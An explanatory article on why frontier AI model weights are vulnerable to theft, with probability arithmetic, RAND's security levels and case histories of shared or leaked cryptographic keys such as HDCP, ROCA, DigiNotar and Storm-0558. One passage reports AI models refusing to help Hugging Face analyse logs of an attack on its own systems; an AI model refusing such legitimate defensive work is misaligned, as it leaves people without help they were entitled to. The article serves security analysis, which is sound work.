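# Single points of catastrophic failure in the security of frontier AI model weights

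## Why one stolen copy of a model is enough

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with a full copy of them and large enough computers can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the current limit of AI capability, often keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet instead. Protecting these weights is now its own branch of computer security. One of its main concerns is the single point of failure, which is one component, key, person or supplier whose compromise is enough to defeat all of the protection.

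### What the weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by large tables of other numbers, layer after layer, and turns the result back into text. The numbers in those tables are the weights. Training adjusts them in small steps, using an enormous amount of data, until the output is good, and then they normally stay fixed. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, described the weights as "massive matrices" that developers keep in data centres and sometimes still on researchers' own laptops.

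The mathematics hardly matters to a thief, because the weights are stored as an ordinary file. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes them as "what amounts to a single computer file" and treats access to them as equivalent to having trained the model, without the expense. Avoiding that expense is most of the benefit to a thief. A study of how to secure weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or less than seven dollars for a million words. Besides computers, a thief needs to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND thought a thief might infer that from the weights themselves.

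Developers have other secrets besides the weights. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Thiergart made the same point about algorithmic secrets, which can be just a couple of lines of code. RAND estimated in 2024 that a frontier model's weights took up terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file even if thousands use the model every day. RAND concentrated on the weights partly because they are both the most valuable part and the part that a developer has some realistic hope of guarding.

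The size of a model's weights only slows down a thief who is copying them. A digital copy is exact, and the original stays in place, so nothing is missing for the owner to notice.

### Why theft is permanent

A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it has no equivalent way to disable stolen weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, run it and pass it on. The developer also can't push a correction to those copies, as it can to a model on its own servers. The same limits apply to a stolen copy from the moment it is taken.

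The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Filters on users' requests and the model's answers, account limits, and monitoring by staff all operate on the developer's systems, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. The stolen weights do retain the developer's training to refuse certain requests, but further training can undo it. Bengio and colleagues found such safeguards much easier to remove from a model whose weights the user holds. A thief has no reputation or licence to lose by removing them.

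A hosted model's safeguards can constrain even users with harmless aims. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted help analysing the logs of an attack on its own systems. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus models refused, and that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model, GLM 5.2. Such safeguards would hinder an attacker too, but only for as long as the attacker has to go through the developer to use the model.

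Weight theft gives the thief the original model. In distillation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes, someone trains another model on the original's outputs and gets an imitation.

A stolen model keeps the abilities it had on the day of the theft, so it can still be misused after newer models overtake it. Bengio and colleagues put the best freely downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones, which means that others may soon be able to download a model as capable as the stolen one for free. This limits the commercial loss and probably matters a good deal to a competitor deciding whether theft is worth the trouble. But a hostile state or criminal group may want only a few months' head start. The thief's advantage also ends only if others choose to release models of the same ability, including any that their developers judge too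 dangerous to release.

### Class breaks, reach and complete copies

Computer systems can fail together in a way that mechanical locks and fences mostly do not. Bruce Schneier's *Class Breaks* (2016) explains to general readers the computer security term "class break", a vulnerability that defeats every system of a kind, not only the one under attack. In his example, a burglar who picks a mechanical lock must start again at the next door, but an attacker who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may be able to make a card that opens every room, and can then share the method with people who have no skill.

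Class breaks and single points of failure overlap but differ. A hotel's master key is a single point of failure for that hotel, whereas a flaw in the lock's design is a class break, because it exposes every hotel that uses the lock, even those that guard their keys perfectly.

The reach of a compromise, meaning the number of systems or organisations it opens, is a separate matter from whether any of those systems holds a complete copy of a model. A flaw in a widely used product can have enormous reach and yield no weights if the machines it opens hold only billing records. A researcher's laptop has a reach of one, but compromising it is enough to steal a model if the full weights are on it. Reach determines whether an attacker gets a complete copy when a developer has divided a model among many machines, because a single fragment is not worth much but a compromise that opens all the machines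 at once exposes the whole model.

Hotel locks also differ from weights in what a repair achieves. Schneier expected attackers to exploit a class break "again and again until the vulnerability is fixed". Fixing the locks makes the hotel's rooms safe from then on, but a developer who fixes a vulnerability protects only the models that nobody has yet taken.

### The arithmetic of many copies

Developers keep more than one copy of a model, since they need it for research and for serving customers, often in several data centres. Suppose that n places each hold a full copy, and that in a given year an attacker breaches any one of them with probability p, independently of the others. One place survives the year with probability 1 − p. All of them survive with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of losing the model is what remains:

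1 − (1 − p)^n

If copies of the weights are kept in 50 places, each with an independent 1% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach is about 39%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has published a measured chance of breach for a frontier developer, but they show how the risk grows with the number of places. At the same 1%, five places give a risk of about 5%, ten give nearly 10%, and a hundred give 63%. Halving the number of places from 50 to 25 lowers the risk to 22%, and so does halving the chance of a breach at each of the 50. A developer can therefore get about the same safety by deleting half the copies as by guarding them all twice as well, and deletion is often likely to be cheaper.

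In practice, some places are guarded less well than others. If forty-nine of the fifty each have a 1% chance of a breach and the last, perhaps a forgotten test server, has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one breach rises from 39% to 51%. Even if the other forty-nine were perfectly secure, it would still be 20%. RAND listed additional, less secure copies as a separate path to the weights, one that stays open however good the main defences are. The same formula covers repeated attempts on one place, with n as the number of attempts, if each has an independent chance of success.

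This reasoning assumes that the places fail independently, which isn't true if they share a weakness. Schneier compared independent and shared failures to two kinds of insurance. Burglaries and house fires strike different homes over the course of a year, while a flood or an earthquake strikes everyone in the neighbourhood or no one. If the whole 1% comes from a single flaw in a component that all fifty places use, then either nobody finds the flaw and every place is safe, or somebody finds it and all fifty fail together.

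The shared flaw lowers the chance of losing at least one copy from 39% to 1%, because the fifty places now face one common risk instead of fifty independent ones. If they all hold the same model, that looks like an improvement, since the thief gains nothing from a second copy. But if they belong to fifty developers with fifty different models, the shared flaw makes a much larger loss possible. When the risks are independent, one model is stolen in a typical bad year, and the chance of losing all fifty is negligible. With the shared flaw, that chance rises to 1%.

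A second reason not to take comfort from the lower figure is that it assumes p stays at 1%, when p depends on what attackers choose to do. As Schneier pointed out, attackers, unlike floods, study the defences and adapt. They have much more reason to look for a flaw that opens fifty doors than for a flaw that opens one. A shared component would therefore have to be much better than the separate ones it replaces just to keep its users as safe as before. Sometimes it is, which is why sensible organisations still share components.

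### RAND's five security levels

The size of p depends mainly on who is attacking. RAND's study proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level should withstand. The study drew on interviews with more than thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and on a catalogue of 38 ways someone might gain access to the weights.

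| Level | What the system should stop | Examples of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a low-priority or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
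| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations of a kind that the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attacker its level is defined against, while at SL5 one could only "plausibly" claim that it does. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable. The levels don't cover insiders, meaning people with legitimate access, until SL3. A company can therefore fully meet SL2 without any particular defence against its own staff, a gap that RAND ranked among the biggest risks at that level.

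RAND offered the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a standard for certification. The experts behind them largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. Public evidence will not easily settle this disagreement because the relevant operations are secret.

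RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the rest. If each layer stops nine attacks in ten, two independent layers let through one attack in a hundred, four let through one in ten thousand, and eight let through one in a hundred million. But if all eight rely on the same component, and the one attack in ten that gets past a layer does so by breaking that component, then one attack in ten reaches the weights, the same as with a single layer. An organisation can count its layers from a diagram, but it is much harder to establish that they are independent, particularly when several suppliers have quietly built on the same component.

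The scale rates how strong an attacker one system can withstand, so it also doesn't measure how many developers a single flaw could affect. Two developers could both be at SL3 and still lose their models to the same flaw on the same day.

### The public record

Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". They noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. But RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a language model from Meta in 2023 and, less clearly, one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases, people who had received the weights legitimately leaked them.

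The statement now needs a qualification because of an incident in autumn 2026. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two intrusions in October. In the second, the attackers came in through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). That article mentioned only "datasets and other AI-related data", but *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's updated notice of 9 November, listed keys, fragments of datasets and "unfinished" model weights belonging to a small number of customers. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also included model weights among the affected data.

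How much this incident changes depends on what "unfinished" means. If the models were still being trained, the intruders may have reached complete files that would run, though less well than the final version. They may have reached nothing usable if the files themselves were incomplete. 杨 did not name the models or their owners. The attackers were a criminal gang seeking access credentials to resell, so the weights may have been incidental. The reach of the attack is clearer, since one compromise affected several organisations, including the software company Notion, which had to warn its customers.

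No frontier developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a complete model by early December 2026. This is decent evidence that no thief has put a frontier model on the open internet, where people would have recognised it, but much weaker evidence that no intelligence service secretly has one. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Attackers of this kind typically go unnoticed for years.

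## When many devices depend on one secret

Schneier (1998) wrote in *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* that a hacker who takes apart one smart card, the plastic card with a chip that banks and governments issue, should learn the secrets in that card but nothing "that will help him break other smart cards in the system". This rule assumes that somebody will eventually get into a card. Schneier's firm examined such products, and he had rarely seen tamper-resistant hardware that worked. When a company sells a million cards, attackers can buy as many as they want to study, but the designers can still decide how much each card reveals.

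Schneier's rule applies to model weights because a developer can encrypt the file. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the key, so the model's security depends on who can get the key and how many machines that key unlocks. Outsiders can't inspect a developer's keys, but they can buy cars, computers and televisions, and the public record on those devices is far better than the record on weights. It includes several different ways of breaking the rule.

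### One key in many products

Pressing the button on a car's remote sends the car a short radio message. The car and the remote share a secret key so that the car can tell its owner's remote from a stranger's transmitter. The remote uses the key to encrypt a counter that goes up with each press, so replaying an old message fails because the car has already seen that number. This protection works only while the key stays secret. *Lock It and Still Lose It* (Garcia, Oswald and colleagues, 2016) found that most cars from the Volkswagen Group, which includes Audi, Seat and Škoda, relied on a handful of keys that the company had used worldwide for almost 20 years.

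Garcia and colleagues analysed four successive versions of the system, and the encryption improved over time. The last version, in cars built from about 2009 to 2016, used a cipher with no known practical weakness. But every car with that version held the same key, so the better cipher gave no protection against anyone who had the key. The carmaker sold almost 100 million cars between 2002 and 2015. Not all of them used one of the four versions, but the researchers had strong indications that the vast majority were vulnerable.

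Anyone with the right key could make a working copy of an owner's remote and open the car without leaving a mark. The copy would not start the engine on its own, because these cars had a separate electronic lock for that. Reports of unexplained thefts from locked cars had partly prompted the research, but Garcia and colleagues did not know whether criminals were already using the flaw. They warned insurers that some claims that looked fraudulent might be genuine.

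The researchers told Volkswagen about the flaw in November 2015 and published their findings in August 2016 without the cryptographic keys. Volkswagen acknowledged the problem. Repairing a car already on the road would have meant updating or replacing both a control unit and the owner's remote, with the testing and certification the car industry requires. Garcia and colleagues thought this unlikely in the short term and advised owners to stop using the remote and lock the door by hand. Volkswagen said its latest generation of cars had individual cryptographic keys, so for most other owners the only practical fix was to buy a newer car.

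Individual keys would not have been enough without a strong cipher. The same researchers studied a second system, common in cars from Ford, Renault, Opel and others, and saw no sign of a worldwide key. They could copy those remotes too, because the cipher was so weak.

Volkswagen shared keys by design, but in a case from 2024, computer makers shared keys that were never meant to be in products on sale. When a modern computer starts, a feature called Secure Boot checks the digital signatures on the first programs before running them. Whoever holds the private half of the top key, called the Platform Key, can change the list of software that the computer accepts. Each manufacturer should create its own Platform Key, but many build on start-up software (firmware) from a specialist supplier such as American Megatrends International (AMI), whose sample code came with a test key. The test key's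 certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and manufacturers should have replaced the key, but a good many shipped it.

For its report *PKfail* (2024), the firmware security company Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware files from the previous decade and found that more than 10% contained an untrusted Platform Key. It found 22 such keys in almost 850 device models, and the earliest affected file dated from May 2012. One key appeared in 364 products from seven makers, including gaming laptops and server motherboards. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, identified this as the key whose private half had leaked.

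Binarly traced that leak to source code posted on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, by someone who apparently worked for a contract manufacturer. The code stayed there for at least four months, and Binarly was the first to report that it contained a Platform Key. An attacker needs privileged access to a computer before he can use the key, but it then lets him run software beneath the operating system, where most security tools don't check.

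A public vulnerability notice had described the mistake in 2016, after which the number of affected releases fell for a few years and then rose again. Binarly suggested that the industry had forgotten about it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) points instead to the lack of an automatic check to stop a key with that warning from going into a finished product, which meant the warning worked only if a person read it. AMI responded that it supplied test keys for development, not production. Phoenix Technologies, another firmware supplier, said that every company in its business had at some time had a customer who failed to replace the test keys.

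A firmware update repairs the flaw by giving each computer a new Platform Key. Binarly (2024) also advised owners to assume that an affected machine was already compromised and to check the lists of accepted software that the key controls. Supermicro had fixed its current firmware by July 2024, while Intel replied that it no longer supported the affected products. Two months after the disclosure, users had submitted 10,095 firmware files to Binarly's free checking service, and Pagani found untrusted keys in 791 of them. Binarly found such keys on medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

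*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) found no affected devices among those released in 2025, as of May. So the industry stopped making new ones about a year after Binarly first reported the problem in April 2024. A computer already in use stays vulnerable until its maker issues an update and its owner installs it. Some keys can't easily be changed even with an update. Matrosov and Pagani were still finding leaked keys for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks the firmware itself, because manufacturers permanently fix a fingerprint of that key into the hardware.

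In another case, Google researchers discovered that AMD processors checked updates to their internal code with a key that had always been public, because it was an example printed in a US government standard.

### Different keys from one master

Unlike Volkswagen, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) gave every device its own key. HDCP encrypts video sent between devices, such as from a disc player to a television, and lets each device check that the other has a licence. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* (by computer scientist Edward Felten, 2010) explains how the keys worked.

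Every device has a public key, which it sends to other devices, and a private key, which it keeps secret. Only a central authority can produce the private key that fits a given public key, using a master key that nobody else should have. When two devices connect, each combines its own private key with the other's public key. If the authority issued both sets of keys, the devices compute the same number and use it to encrypt the video. This lets a player and a television from different companies recognise each other without contacting anyone else.

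This seems to satisfy Schneier's rule, since a thief who extracts the key from one television gets only that television's key. According to Softpedia's *Intel Not Very Concerned About HDCP Copy Protection Crack*, the authority could also revoke a compromised device's key, and the device would then stop working with future content.

On 13 September 2010 somebody posted the master key on a public website. Intel, which had created HDCP, tested the key and confirmed within days that it was real, according to BGR's *Intel: HDCP Copyright Protection Keys Are Real*. Anyone could now generate valid device keys, which only the authority had been able to do. An eavesdropper could work out the private keys of any two devices and read the video passing between them, and an unlicensed manufacturer could issue itself unlimited valid keys. Revocation could not help, because there was no longer a short list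 of bad keys to block. TechRadar's *Intel: Hi-def signal hack is real* reported that most high-definition products used HDCP, including disc players, set-top boxes and video games.

The authority may have kept its own copy of the master key secure. Fourteen years after the key became public, segher and Wanda said in a talk called *The master key* that they had derived it themselves and then published it. In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues had warned in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that a weakness in the scheme could expose the authority's master secret. The industry kept selling devices that depended on that secret during the nine years between the warning and the key's publication.

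Nobody repaired the installed devices. According to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*, an Intel spokesman said the company expected licensed manufacturers to carry on as before and would use its legal options against unlicensed ones. The technical answer was a second version of HDCP with standard encryption, which helped only people who bought equipment that used it. Two years after the leak, Green (2012) still assumed in *Reposted: A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* that his readers' televisions ran the first version.

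Felten expected consumers to notice very little. He thought HDCP had served mainly to control the electronics market, and that large manufacturers would keep buying licences whether or not the encryption worked. Intel could therefore rely on contracts and lawsuits instead, which deter a company that sells televisions in shops. They would do much less to deter a foreign intelligence service that had the master key to a developer's servers.

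### Different keys from one flawed generator

HDCP's designers could have avoided a master key by letting each device generate its own random key. Many smart cards do this because a key that is generated inside the chip and never leaves it has no copy anywhere else. Infineon, a large chip manufacturer, supplied chips that generated RSA keys this way. RSA is a widely used method of encryption and digital signature in which each owner has a private key and a matching public key that anyone may see.

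*Public disclosure* (2017), from the CRoCS cryptography laboratory at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, announced that the chips had been generating weak keys since at least 2012. The fault, known as ROCA, was in the software that generated the keys. An outsider could calculate a chip's private key from its public key alone, even though there was no master key and the chips did not need to share a key. The laboratory and its partners noticed the problem while studying the statistics of many smart-card keys. The affected chips had passed two demanding security certifications, one American and one international.

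Estimates of the number affected vary widely. CRoCS had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys by October 2017 and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) put the number of devices at tens of millions or more. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) gives a figure of at least a billion chips. The chips were in passports, driving licences and access cards, and in the security modules of computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu.

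The flaw affected Estonia most severely. People there use their identity cards to log in to, and sign documents with, some 5,000 public and private services, and around 800,000 cards had the faulty chip in a country of 1.3 million. The researchers found the flaw at the end of January 2017 and told Infineon, the chip's supplier, at the start of February, agreeing to wait eight months before going public. They told the Estonian government on 30 August, about seven months after Infineon learned of the flaw. Estonia's Information System Authority later wrote that the channels it had relied on, including notification by vendors, had failed.

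Replacing the cards would have taken at least a year, according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, an account by the Estonian technology company Cybernetica. But the same chips could also generate elliptic-curve keys, using separate software that did not have the flaw. Estonia already had a system for updating cards over the internet, and it released an update on 25 October, eight weeks after the warning. Mass updating began on 31 October and immediately ran into technical trouble because the system had never served so many people at once. On 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, which blocked their electronic use until the owners updated them. About 330,000 cards had been updated a month later, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

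By the end of March 2018, 494,000 cards had been renewed, or 95% of those that people used electronically, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The government then permanently revoked the certificates of nearly 300,000 others. It knew of no case of anyone abusing the flaw. Much of this good outcome was luck. The authority said that Estonia would have suffered far more if the card had contained only one cryptographic library. Few owners of the other billion chips had a remote update system and a spare cryptographic method already installed.

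ROCA also differs from the Volkswagen and HDCP cases in what the second victim costs. Suppose that an attacker spends D once, on finding the weakness, and then v on each device. The cost of opening n devices is

D + n × v

With a shared key or a known master key, v is close to zero, and the millionth device costs hardly more than the second. If the keys are fully independent, there is no useful D, and the attacker pays the full price for every device. ROCA fell in between. CRoCS estimated that computing one private key of a common length (2,048 bits) would cost $20,000 to $40,000. At the lower price, the keys for all 760,000 affected Estonian ID cards would cost about $15 billion, which made an attack on all of them unrealistic. Cybernetica put the electricity alone at about $1,000 per key, so an attacker who already owned the computers would pay about $760 million.

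These sums protect a population better than they protect any one member of it. A thief after model weights may need only one key, not 760,000, and $40,000 is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

### Different keys and independent keys

Estonia's cards had another fault, unrelated to Infineon's software. The rules required each card's private key to be generated on the chip and never leave it. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, found from public certificates that the manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip. In several cases it had put the same private key into the cards of different people, who could then have impersonated each other.

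Those duplicates were easier to see than the larger problem, which was that the manufacturer, Gemalto, had generated keys outside the chip. ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* reported that it had done so for more than 74,000 cards, and that the police had sued it for €152 million. Most of those keys may have been sound and unique. But each had existed, at least briefly, on equipment that handled many other people's keys, so a thief with access to that equipment could have collected them without touching a card. The police board wanted to be sure that the private keys "cannot be anywhere else but in the card chip", according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*. It could not be sure, so it replaced the cards named in that notice, although Gemalto denied any violation.

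More keys also take more work to manage. Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware and six in Acer's. If one of Acer's keys leaks, a large share of its computers need an update. A leak at Lenovo should affect far fewer, but Lenovo has 154 secrets to store and track. An organisation with that many keys will be tempted to generate them all with one tool and keep them in one vault, which is easier but recreates the single point of failure.

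Different keys limit the damage from a compromise only if their origin, storage and generator are also independent. A developer that gives each server its own key still has to find out whether some other secret is enough to calculate them all, whether any one system holds or has ever held copies of many of them, and whether the same software or chip model produced them. Comparing the keys with one another is not enough, because it would have caught the duplicates Parsovs found but missed the problem with HDCP's device keys.

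## When one issuer vouches for everyone

Even when every device has an independent key, a computer still needs a way to recognise a user or website it has no record of. Large networks usually rely on a central issuer for this. The issuer checks the identity of a user or website and signs a statement confirming it, and every system that trusts the issuer accepts the statement without checking further.

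An employee who logs in at work, for instance, proves her identity once, to a login server. The server sends her browser a token, a short piece of data with her identity and an expiry time, signed with a private key. The mail server and the file store can then check the signature with the matching public key. *Microsoft hit by Storm season*, an explanation of such systems by the security company Sophos, points out that the login server doesn't have to share a list of valid tokens, which would need regular updates and might leak. Websites have a similar arrangement, in which a company called a certificate authority signs a certificate that links a site's name to its public key, and browsers come with a list of the authorities whose signatures they accept.

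A valid signature shows only that somebody used the issuer's private key. Anyone who gets hold of that key, or of the machines that use it, can impersonate any person or website the issuer could have vouched for. A mail server that trusts the issuer would accept the forgery, however well its owners have secured it. The key shared by Volkswagen's cars also opened a huge number of systems, but every car had a copy. An issuer can keep its signing key in one well-guarded place, which should make the key much harder to steal, but it has to guard that place for as long as anyone trusts the key.

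### RSA's records of its customers' secrets

RSA, an American security company, sold small devices called SecurID tokens to organisations that wanted more than a password from staff who logged in remotely. Each token displays a number that changes at short intervals, and the employee types in the current one. The token calculates these numbers from its own secret, called a seed. The numbers can't be truly random because the login server has to know which one a token is showing (Ullrich, *Lockheed Martin and RSA Tokens*, 2011). A second copy of the seed therefore has to exist somewhere, and RSA held these copies centrally for its customers.

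RSA's records gave a thief much the same power as a certificate authority's signing key, since anyone with a device's seed could calculate the code it would show. On 17 March 2011 the company announced that intruders had taken information about SecurID from its systems, but it did not specify what they had taken. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA offers to replace compromised SecureID tokens*, RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, assured customers that the information "does not enable a successful direct attack" on any of them. RSA acknowledged that it might weaken SecurID against a "broader attack". *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011), a post on a Columbia University blog, criticised this secrecy because the many companies and government agencies that relied on the devices needed details to judge their own risk.

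By late May the press was reporting an attack on Lockheed Martin, a large American defence contractor. IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* quoted an open letter in which Coviello said RSA had confirmed on 2 June that the attackers had used information stolen from RSA. The confirmation came eleven weeks after the first announcement. Lockheed Martin shut down remote access to its internal network and began replacing 45,000 SecurID devices, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*.

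Accounts differ on how many other customers could get new devices. *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011) quoted Coviello as saying RSA was ready to replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have", while IT Pro reported that RSA had limited the offer to customers protecting intellectual property and corporate networks. Defence companies went first because RSA thought the thieves were probably after defence secrets. Computerworld's *EMC expects RSA breach cost US$81.3 million* reported that EMC, RSA's parent company, put the cost of helping customers at $66.3 million for April to June alone.

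RSA may have been right that the damage was limited. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US Congress in October 2011, Coviello (2011) said the company knew of only one attack on another organisation in which the stolen information had played a part, and that the target had reported it as unsuccessful. eWeek's *Northrop Grumman, L-3 Communications Hacked via Cloned RSA SecurID Tokens* had reported attacks on two more defence contractors. Northrop Grumman would not comment and had reportedly switched to another supplier's devices immediately after the RSA breach, so the connection between that breach and the reported attack on Northrop Grumman is doubtful.

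RSA had still not said exactly what had been stolen when it began replacing tokens, according to Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens*. Thirteen years later, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reported that the intruders stole secret keys used to generate the codes for a product with tens of millions of users. Giving each device a different secret had not helped, because the thieves did not need to touch a device.

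### DigiNotar's false certificates

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose signature browsers accepted worldwide. It also supplied certificates for Dutch government services and electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates. The fullest account is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation by the security company Fox-IT for the Dutch interior ministry.

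The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. Those 531 carried only 53 different names, although *Analysis of 'Operation Black Tulip'*, a notice from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, described false certificates for hundreds of websites.

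DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments and kept its certificate servers in one that could not be reached directly from the internet. But the firewall rules contained many exceptions for traffic between segments, and the intruder worked inwards from one to the next. DigiNotar also kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs on request without releasing the keys. The intruder controlled all eight servers that sent requests to the module, and so could get certificates signed whenever the right key was active, without extracting it.

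Staff activated the keys with smart cards, and DigiNotar could not produce records of when they had done so. Some servers had been signing routine lists automatically, so their keys were active and could have been abused. The card for the certificates used in shop payments had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout, so the intruder probably could not use those keys.

One false certificate did most of the known harm. It covered Google's websites, and in August somebody used it to pose as Google and intercept the traffic of people trying to reach the real sites. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of people, since a household can share one address and one person can use several. The attacker could probably read victims' Gmail messages, collect their passwords, and use their mailboxes to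 reset the passwords of other accounts.

Most of these people had probably never heard of DigiNotar, and Google had not asked it for the certificate. Their browsers accepted the certificate because DigiNotar was on the list. A compromised certificate authority can therefore affect far more than its own customers, and a website's owner can't reduce the risk by choosing a better authority for the site's certificates.

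### A consumer key that opened business email

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service. It forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that reviewed the case for the US government, the group reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns.

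Together with a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, the key gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, and it would have worked on some other applications too. Microsoft believes the group chose only a few targets to lower its chance of detection.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It changed the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, but stopped altogether after one change contributed to a major outage that year. It had no automatic system to warn staff that an old key was still in use.

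Even so, the key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also worked for business accounts. Customers wanted applications that could serve both kinds of account, so in 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both in one list. It gave developers a software library that checked whether a signature was genuine, but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. Microsoft's documentation covered the second check, but when the mail system moved to the combined list in 2022, its developers assumed the library did both.

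The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It reached these conclusions partly because other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Amazon and Oracle, for instance, used separate keys for each customer.

The Board could not establish how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer able to break the encryption and an insider who stole the key when it was created. In September 2023 it told the public that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft said staff had moved the file to a less protected network, where the group had taken over an engineer's account. But Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted the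 error to the Board four months before it told its customers in March 2024. It still thought a mistake of that general kind was the most likely explanation.

Storm-0558 may also be linked to the RSA theft. Google connected at least one entity tied to the group to that theft and to a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. General Keith Alexander, then head of US Cyber Command, also blamed China for the RSA theft, according to Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012). In the 2009 campaign, the intruders looked for the source code of login systems and for where companies managed their keys. If Google is right, the same people have been pursuing issuers for well over a decade, as one would expect of attackers who choose targets that give them access to many others.

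### Who noticed, and when

RSA discovered the attack on its systems while it was in progress. Coviello told Congress this was unusual, citing a study by the telecoms company Verizon in which an outsider had alerted the victim in 86% of breaches. The other two issuers needed outside help.

DigiNotar found the first signs itself. It had an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had not been working. When staff restored it on 19 July, nine days after the first false certificate, it showed a mismatch. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem, but it had missed the Google certificate. On 28 August, seven weeks after the first false certificate, a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome, Google's own browser, which made an extra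 check on certificates for Google's sites.

Microsoft learned of its intrusion from a customer, the State Department, which saw unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known misuse of the key. The next day a rule written by the department's security staff, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts, and the staff contacted Microsoft. The rule relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. A week later Microsoft told the Commerce Department that it was also a victim, but the department did not have that licence and so could not look back through its own records. Microsoft at first suspected ordinary stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to work out that someone else was signing tokens with its key.

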